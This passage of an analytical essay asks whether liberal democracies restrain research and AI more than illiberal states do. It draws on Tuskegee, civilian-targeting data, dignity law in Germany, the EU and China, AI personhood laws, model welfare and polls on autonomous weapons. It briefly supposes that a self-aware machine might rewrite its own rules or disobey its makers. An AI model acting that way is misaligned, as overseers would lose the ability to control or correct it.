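The Tuskegee syphilis study was a government's own project, and the government was that of the United States. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis. Its researchers did not obtain informed consent. They said they were treating the men for "bad blood", and offered free examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice. The researchers never offered it, as the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* acknowledges. (The CDC, the federal public health agency, later took over the study.)

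Unlike the Soviet programme, the study was known within the profession. In 1936 the researchers published a major paper on untreated syphilis in the men, and they published more in the decades that followed. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, objected internally in the 1960s. In 1969 the CDC convened a panel, mostly of its own researchers, which recommended continuing the study. A staff member of the Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation that helped pay for the men's burials, sat on that panel, according to the fund's timeline (2022).

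Buxtun finally leaked documents to the press, and Jean Heller's story appeared on 25 July 1972 (Associated Press, *50 years later*, 2022). By October a new panel had judged the study "ethically unjustified", and a month later the government ended it. The survivors and families won a $10 million settlement in 1974. That year Congress also tightened oversight of experiments on people by passing the National Research Act. No president apologized until 1997.

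Alabama in 1932 was not a liberal democracy for Black men, most of whom the state kept from voting, and a defender of the claim could cite this in reply. But the study continued for seven years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The reply also reduces the claim to the idea that democracies restrain themselves towards people with enough political power to make trouble, which falls well short of a belief in the dignity of every person. Anthropic's limit on surveillance, which protected only Americans, fits this narrower claim.

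### Democracies and enemy civilians

If belief in dignity were enough to restrain democracies, they should spare enemy civilians more often than other states do, even though those civilians cannot vote. Alexander Downes, an American political scientist, tested this on interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), his data set gives low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths for each side, and separately records any evidence that a government targeted civilians directly.

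In *Restraint or Propellant?*, an article covering the wars of 1900 to 2003, Downes (2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Democracies also did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars.

Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* gives two main reasons why governments attack civilians. Some want to seize territory and see its inhabitants as a threat. Others become desperate as a war drags on and losses mount, and hope to force a surrender by making the enemy's population suffer. Democracies are especially prone to this desperation because voters punish leaders for long wars and heavy losses. Accountability to voters, which ought to restrain a government, therefore pushes it to win quickly, even by harming foreign civilians, who cannot vote in its elections. One of Downes's examples is the British blockade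 that starved German civilians in the First World War.

The main reply comes from James Morrow, who scored violations of the laws of war in twentieth-century conflicts on a five-point scale. Charli Carpenter summarises the exchange on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. Morrow agrees that regime type alone does not predict attacks on civilians, but finds that it has some effect when combined with whether a state has ratified the relevant treaty. A democracy may therefore behave better once it has ratified. But Morrow also found that states complied less with the protection of civilians than with any other law of war he studied.

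The numbers have weaknesses too. The historian Strachan (2008) points out in *Victims of War* that nobody knows the civilian toll of the First World War even to the nearest million, and that it is hard to say who counts as a civilian. The two world wars probably account for much of the totals, since few other wars gave democracies both the motive and the means to kill on that scale. The numbers also cover only interstate wars, so they leave out what governments do to their own people. No liberal democracy has killed its own citizens on the scale of Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China. Downes therefore refutes the idea that democracies are gentler to everyone, but they may still be gentler to their own citizens.

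### When restraint moves the work abroad

Comparisons between countries also mislead when restrictions in one country push research into another. In July 2019 the newspaper El País reported that scientists had made embryos with both human and monkey cells, hoping eventually to grow organs for transplant. They had worked in China "to avoid legal issues", according to Lanese's *First Human–Monkey Chimeras Developed in China*. But the project's leader, Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte, was based at the Salk Institute in California, and other team members came from a Catholic university in Spain.

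American law did not forbid the experiment, but the National Institutes of Health refuses to fund work of this kind. The researchers later gave a more practical reason for choosing China: monkey embryos are expensive and hard to procure, but available there (Lifeboat Foundation's *International team creates first chimeric human-monkey embryos* (2023) reposts their account). Both explanations may be true, because a country with fewer objections to primate research will tend to have more primates in its laboratories.

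The scientists also worked within limits in China. According to the Salk Institute, Izpisúa Belmonte's team, working with Kunming University of Science and Technology on a study published in 2021, ended all the experiments 19 days after injecting the human cells. Sixth Tone, a Chinese state-owned outlet, reported in *Scientists Create Human-Monkey Hybrids, a Step Closer to Growing Organs* that they stopped for ethical reasons.

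Work can move in this way without anyone breaking a rule. When a government bans an experiment on its own territory or withholds public money, a scientist can keep his post at home and find a partner in a country where the limit does not apply. The results then appear in an international journal, where researchers in the more restrained country can use them too. Someone counting experiments by location would call China permissive and the United States restrained, even though an American institute led the project.

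Scientists looking for looser rules may find them in a democracy. Roger Pedersen, a stem cell researcher, left California for Cambridge, England, in 2001 while the US government debated funding for embryo research. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people. He had arranged for the embryo to be implanted in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules".

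### Exposure, war and the speed of correction

The Tuskegee study ran for forty years before the public heard of it, and ended four months later. The expanded Soviet programme ran for almost eighteen years before a scientist defected and described it, and 25 years after that, foreign inspectors still could not enter three of its laboratories. Going by these two cases, democracies are not much better at avoiding a grave wrong, but they are far better at ending one that has become public. They also treat the person who exposes it differently, since Buxtun could give documents to a reporter and stay in his own country, while the Soviet scientist had to flee his.

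Secrecy explains only part of this. The Tuskegee study appeared in medical journals, where any doctor could read about it, but this did not help the men until a newspaper reported it to people outside the profession. The Soviet Union lacked a public that could learn of a programme and then make it politically difficult to continue. China punished He Jiankui quickly without such a public, though some of the pressure came from foreign scientists and journalists.

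If Downes is right, war weakens the democratic advantage because leaders who fear defeat will do things they would otherwise rule out. Democracies that think of AI as a contest they must not lose could weaken that advantage in the same way.

Apart from Downes's data, the evidence here comes from a few cases that became famous because somebody exposed them. The Soviet programme is well documented partly because the Soviet state collapsed, and a closed state that survives may be hiding others. The balance also depends on which cases are chosen. China's use of organs from executed prisoners, which a vice-minister acknowledged in 2005 and officials promised to end only from 2015, would strengthen the claim. Including Sweden would weaken it, because one of the world's most stable democracies kept its sterilisation laws into the 1970s. Doctors sterilised tens of thousands of people under those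 laws, many of them under pressure.

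## Ideas of the person and whether they reach the machine

Some people who expect illiberal states to pursue human-like AI without liberal restraints attribute this almost entirely to beliefs about the person. In *Citizen Robot*, a 2018 essay in Cato Unbound, the social scientist Roland Benedikter predicted that China and Saudi Arabia would cross every ethical boundary the West had drawn around human-like machines. He thought they lacked the "inhibitions provided by an adequate history of ideas". If he was right, European texts about the person should forbid things that Chinese texts allow, and the difference should appear in law.

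### Kant on persons and things

The best-known European argument is Kant's, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguishes things, which have value only because somebody wants them, from persons, who are rational beings that can set their own ends and act on principles. Because persons can do this, their worth does not depend on what anyone wants. From this Kant derives the rule that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "as an end withal, never as means only".

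The word "only" matters because a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the fare and could have refused. Kant's own example of using someone only as a means is a lying promise. If I borrow money I never intend to repay, the lender cannot agree to what I am really doing, because the deception works only if he doesn't know about it.

A companion service that persuades a lonely man that somebody misses him, so that he keeps paying, resembles the lying promise. The resemblance disappears if he knows he is talking to software and likes it anyway. So Kant's rule counts against deception by companion services but not obviously against the services themselves. The bank software that rejects a loan is a harder case. The applicant has nobody to reason with, but a clerk who follows a fixed table treats him in much the same way. He might reasonably accept either procedure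 if he could see the rule and contest the result. Opponents of autonomous weapons extend the complaint about having nobody to reason with to a machine that picks a man to kill from a pattern in its data.

Kant applies his rule to "man and generally any rational being", so it does not depend on species. A machine that only worked out how to reach its owner's goals would be a thing, but one that set its own ends and recognised moral laws as binding on itself would be a person, whatever it was made of, and its maker would wrong it by treating it as mere property. Nobody has a reliable test for telling the two kinds of machine apart from outside. Personhood in this passage depends on reason, so a machine that could suffer but not reason would still be a thing, as an animal is.

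### Made in God's image

In the book of Genesis, God creates human beings in his own image. Catholic theologians conclude from this that all human beings have equal dignity, whatever they can or cannot do. A newborn baby has it, and so does a woman with advanced dementia. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) sets out this doctrine of the person before he discusses AI.

Leo XIV then denies that AI could share in it. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from the encyclical, he says that AI systems have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no conscience. He accepts that simulated friendship, or even love, can sometimes help people, but warns that it can give less discerning users "the illusion of a relationship with a real personal subject". He objects to machines judging people, because machines cannot tell good from evil or take responsibility for the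 consequences.

Leo is even stricter about replacement. *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026) quotes his view that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Taken literally, this would rule out general AI that outperforms people. But Leo concedes that AI already surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing power, and he does not ask anyone to reject the technology, so he is probably not talking about performance.

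Leo writes that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than they build them, and that nobody yet understands how the systems represent and process information internally. This is in tension with his certainty that they feel nothing. His certainty comes from a doctrine about what a human being is, so examining a machine could not change it. Kant's definition of a person could one day include a machine, but Leo's could not, so "the Western idea of the person" leads to two different conclusions about artificial minds.

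### Confucian roles and relationships

Confucian writers start from a person's relationships. When asked about government in the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, Confucius replied that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. People become good by learning to fill such roles well, with the help of courtesies and ceremonies that Confucians call *li*, or ritual. Individuals also have worth of their own in Confucian thought. Mencius, who taught in the fourth century BC, held that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that every person has something within that deserves honour.

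These texts imply a fairly strict standard for machines that stand in for people. Confucius complained that his contemporaries thought themselves good children because they fed their parents. He said that people also feed their dogs and horses, and that without reverence he saw no difference between the two. A robot can feed an old man, wash him and chat to him, but it cannot supply his son's reverence. A Confucian might welcome the robot if it gave the son more time to sit and talk with his father, but condemn it if the son stopped visiting.

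Confucius also thought that people ruled by regulations and punishments learn to stay out of trouble but develop no sense of shame. A government that watches its citizens with cameras and scores them by algorithm comes close to what he advised against.

Confucians could disagree about whether a machine might become a person. If roles and relationships make someone a person, a robot that had been a good colleague for twenty years might earn some standing, whether or not it had feelings. A follower of Mencius would want to know whether the robot felt alarm and compassion when it saw a child about to fall into a well, because Mencius thought anyone who lacked that response was not human.

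China's oldest moral texts therefore contain the inhibitions that the country supposedly lacks, but they do not give individuals a claim they could press against the ruler in court.

### Dignity in German and EU law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, gives the individual such a claim. Article 1, as translated in the Protection of Conscience Project's *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The basic rights that follow bind the legislature, the executive and the judiciary "as directly applicable law". Parliament may not remove this principle by amendment. Anyone who believes a public body has violated their basic rights can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down statutes.

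The court has often used a test, which owes much to Kant, under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. In 2006 it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that destroying the plane to save people on the ground would use its passengers as objects in a rescue operation.

In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court considered police software. Police in the state of Hesse had been using a program from Palantir, Karp's company, to combine and search data they already held. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, challenged the law that permitted this, as it describes in *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. In the headnotes to *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court held that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data goes into it. The right in question,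 to control information about oneself, rests partly on the dignity clause. The court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), announced that provisions in both states were unconstitutional.

According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), the judges confined the technology to cases with an "identifiable danger" rather than banning it. Hesse rewrote its law within months, and the police kept Palantir's software despite the kind of restraint that Karp complains about.

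The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state, bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, predictions based only on a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, and most software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools. The bans apply to public authorities as well as companies. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

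But the act does not cover AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Creeping Toward Dystopia*, the British economic historian Skidelsky (2023) criticised such exemptions in the draft. He contrasted Europe's rules, which start from rights, with China's, which start from political stability, and feared that the two would converge because governments put security first in tense times. Lawmakers kept the exemptions, so an autonomous weapon falls outside the AI Act, although a German one would still have to satisfy Article 1 of the Basic Law.

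### Dignity in Chinese law

China's constitution also protects dignity. Article 38 makes the personal dignity of citizens inviolable and bans insulting, libelling or falsely accusing them. The drafters wrote this in 1982, when people remembered how Red Guards had paraded teachers and officials through the streets in dunce caps during the Cultural Revolution. The article mainly concerns humiliation, so it is narrower than the German clause, but it could easily extend to a public blacklist compiled by an algorithm.

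The larger difference is in enforcement. No Chinese court can strike down a law for violating Article 38, and in 2016 the Supreme People's Court told judges not to rest their decisions on the constitution. The power to interpret the constitution belongs to the standing committee of the national legislature, which the party leads. Citizens may ask the committee to review a government regulation, and such reviews occasionally lead to change. After one in 2019, the committee abolished a system under which police could detain sex workers and their clients for up to two years without trial. But citizens have no right to a ruling and cannot challenge a national statute this way.

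Dignity has more force in the Civil Code, which devotes a book to personality rights. These cover a person's name, likeness, reputation and privacy, and other interests arising from personal freedom and dignity. Chinese courts have applied these rights in cases involving AI. Users of one bookkeeping app could create an "AI companion", and many gave theirs the name and face of a well-known man. The Beijing Internet Court ruled that the app's company had violated his rights to his name and likeness, and his general right to freedom and dignity. The Supreme People's Court published the ruling in 2022 as a model for other judges.

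He won against a company, as the law lecturer Guo Bing did against the wildlife park. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law also applies to government bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers, but if they don't, it makes their superiors or the regulators responsible for correcting them.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What a person can do if the state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
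| German Basic Law, Article 1 | Every public body, including parliament | Bring a constitutional complaint, which can bring down a statute |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public authorities, except in military, defence and national security work | Complain to a national regulator or go to a national court |
| Chinese constitution, Article 38 | In principle everyone, including state bodies | Ask the legislature's standing committee to review a regulation, with no right to a ruling |
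| Chinese Civil Code, personality rights | Mainly companies and private persons | Use other laws to sue over some official acts, but not over a statute |

### "Must" and "as much as possible"

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that culture shapes how China and Europe write their AI principles. They compared two documents from 2019: eight principles from the committee that advises China's science ministry, and seven requirements from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The European group wrote that AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese committee wanted developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The European group required transparency, while the Chinese committee asked for its continuous improvement. Under fairness, the European group wrote about gender, ethnicity and disability, and the Chinese committee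 wrote about backward industries and poor regions.

Fung and Etienne trace the European wording to Kant and to the memory of totalitarian rule. They see the Chinese wording as Confucian, because it describes an ideal towards which virtuous leaders guide the community. They also observe that both sides promise privacy, but European rules protect a person's data from companies and the state, while in China "the state retains full access".

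The last point holds up well. The contrast between "must" and "as much as possible" is weaker, because neither document was law. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, had the job of drafting its red lines, which were to include autonomous weapons and social scoring. By his account, other members objected to the term "red lines", and the published text used "critical concerns" instead. If he is right, Europeans also softened their principles, and bargaining with industry shaped the wording at least as much as Kant's philosophy did.

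China's later texts are firmer than the ones Fung and Etienne studied. The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 gave people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and halt the system. The Personal Information Protection Law, which is binding, requires companies to ensure that automated decisions are transparent and fair. It also lets people reject a decision made by software alone if it has a major effect on their interests, a right similar to one Europeans gained in 2018.

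Fung and Etienne also thought China unlikely to regulate AI broadly until people had used it widely and it had done serious harm. Yet China's internet regulator proposed rules in April 2023 for all public services that generate text or images. This was less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most Chinese chatbots had not yet opened to the public. The draft required the content to be true and accurate. The final version, issued in July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but it kept the absolute ban on content that incites people to subvert state power. Political control explains better than Confucian ideas why the regulator relaxed a demand that was costly for companies but kept one that protected the party.

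Even a firmly worded text may not change how a state that endorses it behaves. In November 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but Chinese police kept their camera networks.

### Testing the cultural explanation

Confucian tradition does not explain how a state treats the person, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan share that tradition with China but treat the person differently. In September 2005, Taiwan's constitutional court struck down a law that required people to give fingerprints before they could obtain an identity card. The judges relied on human dignity and privacy, much as German judges later did in the Hesse case. South Korea's constitutional court had upheld a similar requirement four months earlier, but it too had the power to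 stop its government, which no Chinese court had.

The region's democracies also differ over AI. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on companies whose systems seriously affect people's lives or rights, and backs some of those duties with fines. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. Fung and Etienne contrast Japan with China. Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, but its people have little trust in their government, and its popular fiction contains many technological nightmares.

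Countries with a Christian heritage are no more uniform. Under Article 21 of Russia's constitution, the state protects the dignity of the person, and nothing may justify diminishing it. The word "dignity" does not appear in the US constitution, so someone comparing only the two texts would wrongly expect Russians to be better protected. Germany was Kant's country, but it wrote its dignity clause because it had produced the Nazi state.

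The comparison covers only four Asian countries, which also differ in wealth, alliances and much else, so it cannot show that tradition has no effect. Tradition may well influence what people find natural or shocking. But countries that share a tradition can clearly have very different laws.

Rulers also choose which parts of a tradition to remember. In 1966 Red Guards wrecked the cemetery in Qufu where Confucius is buried. In 2013 Xi Jinping visited the town and praised the study of Confucius's thought. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, promoted a "harmonious society", and Chinese internet users began to joke that a deleted post had been "harmonised". In 1994 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, argued that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asian culture. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied the same year that Mencius had allowed the people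 to overthrow a king who governed badly.

Confucian philosophers of technology make a similar reply about machines. Pak-Hang Wong thinks that Confucian ethics has its own standards for judging a technology, which focus on the roles and rituals through which people learn to treat one another well. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), he worries that people who deal with robots instead of other people will get less practice at being good. This objection covers cases that a theory of rights can miss. For example, a widower who knows that his companion is software has not been deceived or lost any right, but he may still be forgetting how to get on with his neighbours.

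He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University who knows the Confucian tradition well, has argued for limiting what intelligent machines can do, above all their use of violence, rather than trying to teach them good values. His call for restraint comes from inside a closed society. The Confucian tradition also contains more dissent than Fung and Etienne allow when they trace Chinese trust in the state to a habit of respecting the heads of state and family. Confucius told a disciple not to deceive his ruler but to oppose him openly, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* obliges a son to argue with a father who is about to do wrong.

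These philosophers show that a Confucian state could restrain itself on its own principles, but not that the Chinese government listens to them. A professor in China can publish a worry about robot carers, but an official who openly opposed the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang would risk his freedom.

### Sophia the citizen

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, had built Sophia with a woman's face and software that let it hold a conversation. The Cato Unbound essay treated the grant of citizenship as a precedent that undermined human rights. It noted that Saudi women could not pass their own citizenship to their children without permission from male relatives.

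Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, calls Sophia's citizenship a gimmick and the robot "essentially a chatbot with a face". Democracies were experimenting too. In 2017, the same year Sophia's citizenship was announced, Tokyo granted "residency" to an online program with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Eight months before Sophia's announcement, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the Commission did not take up the idea.

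Chesterman distinguishes between making an AI system a legal person because it is convenient and doing so because the system deserves it. For convenience, the law treats companies as persons so that they can own property and be sued, and it has given a similar status to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A state can do the same for AI systems whenever it likes, because states grant legal personality. But Chesterman warns that companies might use electronic persons to shift risk away from themselves.

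Neither reason explains why Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the robot Sophia. Doing so solved no legal problem, and nobody in Riyadh argued that the robot had a mind. The decision is weak evidence that the government lacks ethical restraint, since a government without scruples about machines would be unlikely to start by making one a citizen. It does show how lightly a monarchy can treat citizenship when no elected legislature or independent court has to agree. In 2021 Saudi Arabia joined the other UNESCO member states in adopting a recommendation on AI that advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality.

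### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved to rule out what Riyadh announced. Idaho and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood in 2022 and 2024, respectively. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard introduced a similar bill in January 2026, arguing that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). An Ohio bill would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities" and preventing them from owning property, running companies or marrying, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

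Both sponsors mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Maynard gave the example of a firm that holds its self-driving car responsible for a crash. Chesterman describes the same danger. It is a good reason to keep liability with people, but a legislature can do that without deciding what AI is. California has done so. Since January 2026, developers and users of AI who are sued there over harm it caused may not argue that it acted autonomously, as the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains.

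Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, wants no doubt about AI's legal status "no matter how sophisticated" it becomes. His bill would settle by statute a question that scientists have not. New York did something similar for children in October 2026. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reported that chatbots there may not lead minors to believe that the chatbots are alive or have human emotions. This is sensible protection if the machines feel nothing, but if one ever did feel something, the law would require its maker to hide this from users under 18.

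These laws restrict what a machine that might have a mind could own or claim, but none of them restricts building one.

### Who would refrain from making a mind?

Some companies have begun to treat the question as open. Anthropic hired a researcher in 2024 to work on model welfare, the possibility that an AI model has interests that people ought to respect. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it had released, so that retiring a model would not destroy it. Anthropic has continued to build new models while taking these measures, which cost it little and would matter only if the models have interests.

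Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, came closer to proposing a limit when he argued in 2025 that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He was concerned mostly for people, who might fall in love with such systems or campaign for their rights. Metzinger was concerned for the machines themselves. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because a conscious machine might suffer and people could make many copies of it. No government has adopted the idea.

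Chinese researchers have both worked towards self-aware machines and warned of their dangers. *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness* (2018), by Zeng Yi and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes robots programmed to recognise themselves in a mirror. A robot can pass such a test by matching the movements it sees to those it is making, so passing does not show that it experiences anything. Zeng also helped to write a set of AI principles that Beijing researchers issued in 2019. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the real danger begins when a machine can reflect on its own rules and rewrite them. American engineers pursue similar goals. Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University builds robots that learn models of their own bodies, and he has spoken openly of self-aware machines as an aim.

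The treatment of animals gives some reason to expect democracies to protect artificial minds better than illiberal states would. In 2022 Britain extended its animal sentience law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the scientific evidence. At that time China had no general national law against cruelty to animals. Campaigners in Britain could publish, lobby and win votes in Parliament, and campaigners for machines could one day do the same. But people in Britain also factory-farm very large numbers of animals that they accept can suffer, and artificial minds would probably be more profitable than those animals.

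An illiberal ruler who cared nothing for self-aware machines might still forbid them, because a machine with its own purposes might disobey. His country could then end up with fewer such machines than a democracy that debated their welfare but kept producing them. Both this forecast and the opposite one are speculative. The evidence consists of a few company policies, some robotics papers and an analogy with lobsters, and no government, liberal or illiberal, is known to have restricted AI research for the machines' sake.

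## What people in open and closed societies accept

China is the only closed society where pollsters have closely studied attitudes to machines that decide to kill, and they find considerable objection there. This is evidence against the claim that people in closed societies see nothing wrong with such machines. But Chinese respondents do accept military AI more readily than Europeans or Americans, which gives the claim some support.

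### Military AI in nine countries

The best evidence is the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force. In both the lethal and non-lethal groups, the AI's role ranges from giving advice to acting alone. The table shows the average ratings in four of the countries.

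| Use of AI | China | Taiwan | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.22 | 5.33 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 5.36 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 | 4.92 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
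| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 | 4.15 |

The system that kills without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more resistance.

Chinese respondents rated this system 0.43 points lower on average than the other two lethal uses. The drop was 0.53 in the United States, 0.71 in Germany and 0.27 in Taiwan. So people in China do distinguish between a machine that advises a soldier and one that replaces him. Their approval falls almost as much as Americans' does, but from a higher starting level.

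Survey respondents also rated their agreement with three statements of principle, including that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Average agreement was 5.08 in China, the lowest of the nine countries, compared with 5.37 in Taiwan, 5.44 in the United States and 5.79 in Germany. This difference fits the claim but is modest, and most Chinese respondents, like most Germans, still seem to have agreed with the statements.

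### Why support is higher in China

Support for military AI was most closely associated with the belief that AI benefits society. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on the seven-point benefit scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force. China had the highest average on both scales, scoring 5.24 on benefits (United States 4.55, Germany 4.25) and 5.27 on hawkishness (United States 4.89, Germany 4.02). By a rough calculation from these figures, the two attitudes are enough to account for the whole gap in overall support between China and Germany, and about three-quarters of the gap between China and the United States.

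Principled opposition to killing by machines had no measurable link with overall support. It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the one between optimism and higher support.

Taiwan does not fit the claim well. Its people elect their government and can criticise their army in print, but they rated the fully autonomous system slightly higher than people in China did. The threat of a Chinese invasion may not explain this, since Finns, who live next to Russia, gave the same system only 4.22. A better explanation may be that Taiwanese respondents were nearly as optimistic about AI as Chinese ones.

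Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. Because China was the only closed society in the survey, the results cannot separate the effect of its political system from the effects of its history, schools or recent economic growth.

Trust in AI seems to vary more with a country's wealth than with its form of government. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. The emerging economies included democracies, such as India and Brazil, as well as authoritarian states, such as China and Egypt.

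Chinese respondents to Jungherr and colleagues' survey were also the least worried about AI's risks. Asked whether people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, they averaged 4.20, against 5.27 in the United States. On whether unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, the averages were 4.89 and 5.59. A Chinese government that wanted to build general AI quickly would therefore face a public with some worries about AI, but fewer than the American public has.

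People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may think their own side cannot do without a dangerous technology. This resembles the argument for racing to develop AI, but a single survey is not enough to confirm that people reasoned this way.

### Older polls and why they look different

Earlier polls found much more hostility. In November and December 2018, Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons, in a poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against them. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose ...* (2019), 60 per cent of respondents in China opposed the use of such weapons, as did 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. Among opponents, about two-thirds in China and 70 per cent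 in both Russia and the United States gave the moral reason that machines should not be allowed to kill.

Regime type did not predict the answers well. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78 per cent, followed by South Korea and Hungary at 74 per cent. By 2018, both Turkey and Hungary had moved far from liberal democracy. India, which holds competitive elections, was the only country where supporters (50 per cent) outnumbered opponents (37 per cent).

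Ipsos warned that its samples in China, Russia, India and Turkey were more affluent and better connected than the general population. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, reported that opposition in China had risen by 24 percentage points since a similar poll in January 2017. A slight change in the question might explain part of the rise, but firmly held beliefs would hardly move so far in two years. Worldwide the results were steadier. A third poll, in 28 countries in December 2020, found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

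The 2026 survey probably looks more favourable mainly because its question was different. In 2018 people were told that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, and were then asked about their use in war generally. In 2026 people judged a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which brings few civilians to mind. By then the war in Ukraine had also made drones and military AI familiar.

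Many Europeans also gave no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who gave no rating tended to be more opposed in principle to killing by machines, so the European averages probably overstate approval, and the real gap with China may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

Researchers disagree about whether questions on autonomous weapons should mention how useful the weapons are. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, found that opposition weakened when a scenario made the weapons more useful than the alternatives. A critic objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had invited people to think only about usefulness, and so had measured when they will set their morals aside rather than what those morals are. Horowitz replied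 in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that his study was meant to show how opposition depends on context. Both kinds of question are useful, but a government that wants such weapons will tell its public how useful they are, so Horowitz's kind is the better guide to what people would accept.

### Testing the dignity objection

The argument about liberal democracies assumes that people there object to killing by machines because it violates human dignity. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested this assumption on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that would choose its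 own target. Participants said which they preferred.

When the story didn't mention mistakes, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Compared with participants who read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, those who read that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to do so had about ten times the odds of choosing the autonomous one. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference.

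A month later, 836 of the same people answered three questions about dignity:

- whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity
- whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans
- whether a machine that executed prisoners would violate their dignity more seriously

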